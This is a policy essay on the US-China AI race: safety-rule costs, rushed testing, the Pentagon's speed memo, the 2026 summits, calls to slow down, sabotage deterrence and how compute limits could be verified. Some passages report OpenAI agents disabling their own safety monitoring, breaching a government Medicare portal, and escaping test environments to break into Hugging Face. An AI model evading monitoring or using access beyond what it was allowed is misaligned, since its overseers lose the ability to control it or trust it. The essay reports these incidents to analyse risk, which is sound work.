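Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States must stay ahead of China, and asks whether removing safety rules would help. Removing them would make sense only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules substantially slowed developers, and faster development made the country safer. Abiri disputes all three assumptions.

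On one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so moving faster might produce only a short lead. Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's advances can help its rivals. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the model showed that an AI system could solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before it answered. Competitors then knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

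A supporter of deregulation can reply that a lead of even a few months could be decisive. If a lead that short couldn't be decisive, the country would be giving up its rules for an advantage that soon disappears.

Abiri also argues that clear rules can help developers because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. He relies largely on research about environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found it generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Manufacturers compete over decades, and a cost that hardly matters to a carmaker could matter to an AI company whose nearest rival is two months behind. Car pollution standards also apply to imports, but American law doesn't reach a Chinese developer building a model for the Chinese army.

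The argument about security is stronger. A Chinese lead is only one of the dangers a government faces. An American model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is dangerous to Americans whichever country is ahead, and so is a model whose weights a foreign spy can easily steal. Rules against these dangers can improve security even if they slow development somewhat. Abiri goes too far in claiming that deregulation guarantees the release of AGI systems nobody can control, since companies have their own reasons to want control. But anyone who defends deregulation on national security grounds should also count these dangers, which the politicians quoted above rarely do.

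### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander estimates the cost of AI safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Rules like California's and New York's require the largest developers to test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and to tell the government what they find. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, on budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million to do the same. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the training cost.

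People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he thinks safety advocates would ask for next.

Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. If costs rise by 2%, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. His figures can be turned into time by assuming that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months:

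| Change | Compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% to costs | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| The US sells China large numbers of advanced chips | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the effects of a proposed loosening of export controls. Those effects are why Alexander doubts the sincerity of people who oppose safety rules because of China but favor selling it chips. By most measurements, Chinese models are closer behind than his figure of one to two years, but this hardly affects the comparison. If the lead comes from a tenfold compute advantage, a 2% cost removes less than 1% of the lead, whatever its length.

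Rohit Krishnan disagrees in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He argues that a company can't keep its safety work separate from everything else, because waiting for approvals slows the whole organization. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Alexander replied in the comments that he had already counted this friction when he raised his figure from 0.1% to 1%. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, when it is "a structural limit on velocity".

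That distinction matters more than the exact percentage. A 2% tax on compute would set the United States back a few days, once. If rules made research 2% slower, it would lose about a week every year. At 10% slower, it would lose over five weeks a year, and a four-month lead would disappear in just over three years. Neither writer has data on how much compliance slows an AI company. Alexander relies on what a few employees told him, and Krishnan relies on an analogy with Facebook.

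I think Alexander is closer to the truth about the laws now in force. One commenter on Krishnan's post observed that the leading companies, except perhaps xAI, already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. A law that requires what a company already does can't slow it down much, but it would make the company's precautions harder to drop when a competitor drops its own.

Other objections concern rules that don't exist yet. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that location checks on chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centers, at a cost of far more than 1%. Another reader pointed out that some advocates want to cap the compute in a training run at the level of the last frontier models, which would cost more each year as companies buy more chips. One reader cited the EU, which promised that its AI Act would make Europe more competitive but is still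 far behind. Another suggested that Europe's technology industry was behind before the EU had any AI rules.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model in their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, which they consider disappointingly short. But that is about as long as Epoch AI's average gap between the best closed and open-weight models, so the delay could use up much of the American lead if Chinese developers didn't wait as well. Alexander's numbers therefore don't show that every safety rule would take up only a little of that lead.

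Safety rules may even help the United States stay ahead. California's law makes developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and location checks would make chip smuggling harder. Alexander also expects a minor AI disaster to provoke much harsher rules than those now under discussion, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation. On theft, Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars. But a company bears only part of the loss if China steals its model, so it may still spend less on security than the country would want.

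### Shorter tests and escape clauses

The best-known report of rushed testing is the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, from April 2025. It said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. The competitors the article named, Google, Meta and xAI, are all American. OpenAI said it had shortened the schedule by using more efficient methods, including automated tests, and this could be partly true.

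The clearest sign that a Chinese model made an American developer hurry came in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Sam Altman praised the model in a public post and added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A company can release a product earlier without cutting tests, for example by spending less time on its design.

Some companies have written competition into their safety policies. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar provision in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024.

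One reasonable argument for such clauses is that blocking instructions for making a weapon in one model prevents little harm if anyone can already download another model that provides them. But the clauses also let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, and they give a company that wants to relax its safeguards an incentive to conclude that a rival's are inadequate. Neither company limited its clause to foreign rivals, so a model from xAI or Meta could trigger it, as could a Chinese open-weight model.

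Developers are poorly prepared for the most serious risks in any case. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on their plans to manage extreme risks. None scored above a D, and DeepSeek and Zhipu scored zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which reproduces the grades, lists race dynamics and corporate indifference among the causes of inadequate testing. We can't tell from the grades which of these is to blame, since a company with no competitors might also neglect a danger that hasn't yet harmed it.

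The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 have the same limitation. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

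These cases show that a leading company was running agents it couldn't fully control, but not that it skipped a test because of a competitor, let alone a Chinese one. Some agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments, so the problem isn't limited to products released too soon. More testing could even lead to more such escapes unless developers also made their test environments more secure.

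In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mainly blames business, warning of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company in that position has more to fear from the American competitor just behind it than from a Chinese one further back.

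Competition among American companies may create most of the hurry, but the story of a race with China makes it harder to pass laws that would reduce it. If a law required all American companies to slow down together, none would fall behind the others. The usual objection to such a law is that China would catch up.

### The Pentagon chooses speed

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his senior staff an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). Few official documents put speed above safety as openly as this one, in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend.

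Hegseth attached several orders to this principle:

- The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion when it buys models.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.
- Officials must remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and weigh risks as if the country were at war.
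- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so a supplier can't add restrictions of its own.

The memo never mentions China. Hegseth writes about "adversaries" and an unnamed enemy, and he attributes the race to the accelerating pace of commercial AI in America. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. But Hegseth also writes that the armed forces must build on their lead over America's adversaries, and he cites the Action Plan, which presents AI as a global race for dominance. The department seems to be hurrying to match American companies because of foreign rivals.

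Because of the 30-day rule, commercial haste can lead to military haste, even if no Chinese company has released anything new. If OpenAI or xAI cuts its testing to beat a competitor to market, the armed forces get a less thoroughly tested model and have at most a month to find its problems before the deadline.

The strategy may also change who decides that a system is safe enough. The Department of the Navy has since adopted its own AI strategy, under which it will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Officers close to the work may understand a system's faults better than officials in Washington, but they have a mission to complete and less time to look for rare failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano likewise expect the department's rapid adoption of commercial models to shift decision-making authority.

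Arbel and Tokson worry that armies in a race will hand too many decisions to AI because it reacts faster than people. They point to Ukraine and Russia, which both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Those two countries are at war, so they face much more immediate pressure to act quickly than the United States and China do.

Hegseth's memo is strong evidence that the race story can lead a government to accept more risk, because he states the reasoning himself. It is weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. The board can't waive tests that Congress requires by law, and commanders have their own reasons to reject a weapon that doesn't work. The memo doesn't show that the department has deployed a dangerous system.

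### Developers that held back

Competition doesn't always force developers to hurry, since some have voluntarily given up an advantage. Besides keeping Mythos 5 from the general public, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 until its filters against misuse improve. But a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so restricting releases does more to prevent misuse than to slow the race toward more capable systems.

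Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. One reader noted in the comments on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

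Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both can be right, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while giving the world almost no extra time. Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors continue all their work.

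Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to cutting a car's speed from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a better figure than 50. Gould and Bostock are slightly less harsh, since they estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

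The delay fits the formal race models fairly well. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model when it announced the delay, and a leader can give up part of its lead for safety. A similar delay by a company that was behind would be more impressive. Amodei also opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Given the race with China, he is evidently willing to give up weeks but not years.

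A Chinese developer made a similar choice, although it was behind in the race. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). For an open-weight model, this is a better precaution than training it to refuse, because users who have the weights can often train refusals away but would have to teach the model anything it never learned.

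Moonshot's decision counts against the claim that Chinese companies will ignore safety whatever Americans do. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous Kimi model, which had scored 33% on the same test. The model it released scored 81% and is still much better at hacking than the previous one. Moonshot can't take back the published weights if that score turns out to be too high.

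## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

If AI were a pure land grab, the United States and China would never agree to hold back, because whatever slowed one would help the other. In 2026 their leaders met three times and made a few agreements, though none limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. But the two governments would have had little reason to make these agreements if they saw no shared danger.

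### The summits of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced new channels for talks, though the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure what the channels would accomplish. Neither side signed anything on AI guardrails, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Analysts at Fudan University, however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

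The leaders met again in Washington on September 24. That morning Trump said that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi took a different position. He told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse. He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which was probably also a complaint about export controls.

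American officials were doing more than Trump's remarks suggested. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI. It was the first of Trump's presidency, though Biden's officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI.

The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on September 25. They included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News reported that both governments confirmed the channel the next day and promised to work faster on military crisis communications.

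It is unclear what counts as an incident, or what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped from their test environment in the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The United States might not think it had to tell China about one American company hacking another, but China might disagree, since the next target could be Chinese.

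Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He preferred a voluntary accord with six American AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump's positions are consistent if he is willing to exchange warnings with China but not to accept limits.

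The third meeting was in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the leaders at the summit that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi urged them to keep technology open (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). In their opening remarks to each other, Xi spoke of managing differences, and Trump predicted that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

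Trump then told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence. He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of the technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement in a CNBC interview on November 20. As AsiaOne reported, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also said AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". That is a much weaker rule, because it might cover only the start of an offensive, whereas the first also covers a drone choosing a target.

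The word "involved" is also vague. The American military's Maven system helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours. If one officer had approved them all, they would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

The commitments that a government has put in writing are the least demanding ones:

| Result | Form | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | What it should produce |
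| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, confirmed by both governments, September | What counts as an incident |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Statements by both governments, September | Deadline |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's remark to NBC, November | What "minimum" means |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks to CNBC, November | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

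In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new agreement goes well beyond that, but it would be easier to rely on if both governments had published the same text.

Rivals can compete intensely and still keep an incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and the Soviet Union went on building nuclear weapons for over two decades. The channel does show that both governments think some accidents would hurt them both, so neither sees the contest as strictly zero-sum. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both sides want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have also praised AI as a way to compete, which she thinks makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

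### Calls from the companies to slow down

The people who build AI have asked for more restraint than their governments have. Employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, with 1,134 signatures. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

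In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the letter's signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They mainly worry that AI will soon do AI research itself, so progress would no longer depend on how fast people can work. If that happens, they want a slowdown that others can verify, Notebookcheck explains. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which made the letter easier to sign but gives governments no guidance on what to build.

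By September, some of the same people wanted to slow down soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development.

On September 12, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Amodei proposed three steps:

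1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together control the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks safety coordination with China but keeps its export controls.

Trump called the executives' fears "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks made nearly the opposite objection, accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies by burdening newer rivals. Sacks also suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

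Sacks has a point about some rules. Anthropic can easily afford a yearly audit that costs $10 million, but the same audit might put a startup out of business. Measures meant to slow development, though, mostly burden the leaders. A company without a frontier model loses nothing if the law makes developers wait before using such a model in their own research. Even if the fear of lawsuits is real, the danger may be real too, since a company can be sued for a cyberattack only if one happens.

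Sacks also argued that a company frightened by its own unreleased model can slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, and Anthropic has since delayed its next training run. But being free to slow down doesn't help a company that is willing to stop only if its competitors do too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the companies' main difficulty, because each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

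The Trump administration has held American companies back. In June it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. It had to use export control law, since no law dealt specifically with AI safety. Fortune reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The White House would hardly have done this if it believed every week counted against China. It evidently accepts some delay when it sees a specific danger, but wants to decide case by case.

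In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: required risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. He still rejects a pause. The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

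Developers could also agree on a limit on how capable their models may become, and allow a developer to pass it only by showing that it has adequate safeguards. This would suit distrustful rivals better than a fixed delay, because the same rule applies to whoever reaches the limit first.

The difficulty is measuring the limit. One possible measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. But reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

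An American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer. Amodei's third step is meant to bring China in, but the United States would be seeking China's cooperation on safety while keeping it short of chips. Chinese officials could see this as an offer to stay in second place.

### Being ahead in order to slow down

Many people who favor caution still want the United States to get further ahead first. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The argument is that a country can stop and test only when it is far enough ahead to keep its lead.

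A country that leads in AI can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead for a while. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China and work at three quarters of their usual speed, using the rest of their time and compute for safety. Each year they make nine months' worth of progress while China makes twelve, so their lead shrinks by three months and China catches up after two years. If the lead were only two months, China would catch up in eight months.

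How much of a lead can be used to slow down depends on who makes the decision. If the best American company is six months ahead of China but two months ahead of the next American company, it can delay only two months before a competitor passes it. The country can use all six months only if a law or an agreement makes its companies slow down together. People who want a lead for the sake of safety therefore have a reason to support such a law, since otherwise nobody may be able to use the country's full lead.

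They also need to say when to start using the lead. There is always a reason to wait for a bigger one, but every month of racing brings more capable systems and leaves less time to work on the dangers. Amodei acknowledges a related tension. He hopes Anthropic can draw other companies toward safer practices, which works best if it is ahead, but he says that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

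China can't tell whether the United States wants a lead in AI so it can proceed carefully or so it can dominate. The same chips and data centers serve both purposes, and the official American aim is global dominance. Even if the current president sincerely promised restraint, a later one could break the promise when China was too weak to object. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that this problem can cause wars that both sides would rather avoid. A country whose rival is growing stronger may attack early because the rival can't guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later.

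The plan to lead first and slow down later therefore depends on China reacting calmly as the United States pulls ahead. If China responds by spending more or taking more risks, as a frightened follower does in the race models, the United States may be unable to slow down without losing its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to building an AI system that would let it dominate its rivals should expect them to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. Schmidt and Wang are unusual critics of an American rush to build superintelligence, because both had warned Washington about losing to China.

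A state could start by spying on a rival's project, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil a training run or damage equipment. If that failed, it could attack openly and eventually bomb the data centers. Because every government knows this, the argument goes, none tries to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the present. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centers away from cities.

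Suppose Chinese leaders think that American domination would be ten times as bad as the retaliation for sabotaging an American project. If sabotage would certainly stop the project, they gain by attacking once they see more than a 10% chance that the project would lead to domination. If sabotage would only halve that chance, the threshold is 20%. American leaders can stay safely below the threshold only if they know roughly where it is and how likely Chinese leaders think domination is.

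Governments could judge when to act more easily in the case of nuclear weapons, because a missile launch is visible and the threat is to retaliate after it. With AI, a government has to attack before any harm has happened, based on a guess about what a rival's research will lead to. Companies improve their models a little at a time, and no release is obviously the last one before a rival dominates. A government could therefore wait too long or attack a project that was never going to succeed.

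Sabotage may also achieve little. Engineers can replace chips, restore weights from a backup and remember the methods they discovered. A country that expects attacks will spread its computing over many sites, put some of them underground and tell its rivals less.

The theory's one advantage over the proposals for a slowdown is that it needs no trust. It may even make an agreement easier, because a country that expects sabotage if it tries to win outright gives up less by accepting a limit. But it fits badly with the plan to lead first and be careful later, because a larger lead gives rivals a stronger reason to attack it. The incident channel agreed in September could help, since an operator whose training run fails may not know at first whether the cause was a fault or an enemy.

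### Checking that the other side has slowed down

Each side will want evidence that the other is holding back. In a stag hunt, each side needs only enough confidence in the other to make holding back the better choice, so the evidence can be imperfect, but it must arrive in time. Monthly inspections would limit a cheater's head start to about a month at most, which is tolerable unless progress has become so fast that a month is decisive.

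Inspectors could most easily start with chips, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced ones and few factories can make them. They could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them to their owners. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles is a precedent. It let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors watch a plant in Utah.

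Counting chips would miss those that companies had already bought, including smuggled ones. This problem shrinks with time, because older chips soon make up a small part of the world's compute. China's own chip factories are a longer-lasting problem, because China would have to let inspectors in just as those factories are making it less dependent on the United States.

Large data centers are hard to hide. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200 chips use 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Satellite images show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and the heat shows roughly how heavily the site is being used. But they don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A site with 5,000 of these chips needs only 3.5 megawatts to run them and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

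Inspectors would have to enter a data center to learn what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described a method for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it holds in memory, and the developer keeps a log of how it trained the model. An inspector takes records from a random sample of chips and checks that they match the log, partly by repeating small pieces of the training.

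The sample can be fairly small. If a developer uses 10% of its chips for a forbidden training run, an inspector who checks 50 random chips has a 0.5% chance of missing the run. If the developer uses 1%, that chance rises to 61%, and the inspector has to check about 300 chips to bring it below 5%. These figures hold only if the developer has declared every chip and can't tamper with the records.

Some of these checks would work now, and others need years of engineering:

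| Check | Possible today? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting newly made chips | Mostly, outside China | Access to Chinese factories |
| Finding large data centers | Yes | Small or underground sites |
| Visiting declared data centers | Yes, if both governments agree | Fear of spying |
| Confirming what the chips computed | Not reliably | Chips that can keep tamper-proof records |
| Confirming that humans approve military strikes | No | Armies won't reveal their systems, and could change the software afterwards |

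The agreement that Bessent described is therefore the hardest one to verify. Each army would have to take the other's word for it.

Outside evaluators could check some things that counting chips doesn't show, such as whether a company is using a new model to speed up its own research. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have the access to check this kind of thing, and Amodei writes that the White House accord recommends similar steps to other companies. But China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and the United States wouldn't let Chinese inspectors see how its best models work. The two countries would need an inspectorate that both accepted, or equipment that reported whether a developer had broken a rule without revealing anything else.

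A rule about public releases would need no inspectors. If both countries agreed that developers should test whether a model could help with biological weapons before publishing its weights, anyone could download the published model and repeat the tests. The rule would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't cover the models that companies keep for their own research, which are the most likely to set off the acceleration that the July signatories fear.
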